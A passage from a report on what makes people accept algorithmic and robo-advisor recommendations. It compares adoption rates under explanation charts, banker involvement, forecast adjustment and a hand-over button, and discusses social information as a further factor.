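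### How the effects compare

The next table compares these changes with the button in the lemonade game that let the adviser decide, and with an explanation tested on real customers. The percentages measure different decisions, so only large differences between rows are informative.

| Change | What people did | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart explaining a robo-advisor's recommendation | Accepted the recommended profile | 55% | 55% |
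| Banker involved in AI advice (online experiment) | Made the recommended loan decision | 65% | 71% |
| Banker involved in AI advice (bank customers, four loans) | Made the recommended loan decision | 68% | 79% |
| Free editing, with a human recommendation as the alternative | Chose the algorithm | 66% | 73% |
| Adjustment of up to 2 percentiles | Chose the model over themselves | 47% | 68% |
| Adjustment of up to €5 | Chose the computer over themselves | 44% | 69% |
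| Button to let the adviser decide | Adopted the adviser's choice | 66% | 94% |

Letting people adjust a forecast had a far greater effect than the chart did in the French trial, partly because people who couldn't adjust the forecast had to give up their own judgment entirely to use it, whereas the French customers could always choose another profile. A firm that already lets customers modify its recommendations probably has much of this benefit.

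Explanations can also change people's reliance as much as a banker's involvement does. The two descriptions in Haubitz and colleagues' demand experiment had effects that large, but in opposite directions. A banker's involvement seems to have a more predictable effect.

Adoption rose when the lemonade button let players give up control, which suggests that people don't always want it. They may want to be able to intervene when they doubt a forecast and prefer convenience when they don't. The players had also seen the adviser make many accurate recommendations by the time they could give up control, whereas participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' first two experiments had to commit before seeing any forecasts.

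Other people's behaviour can also raise uptake. Judek, in *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, found that people forecasting share prices were more willing to use an algorithm if most earlier participants had used it. Earlier users' choices could help the next customer judge the algorithm's accuracy if those users had seen its results, but would be almost no help if they had chosen it because of a banker's name or a token right to adjust its forecasts.
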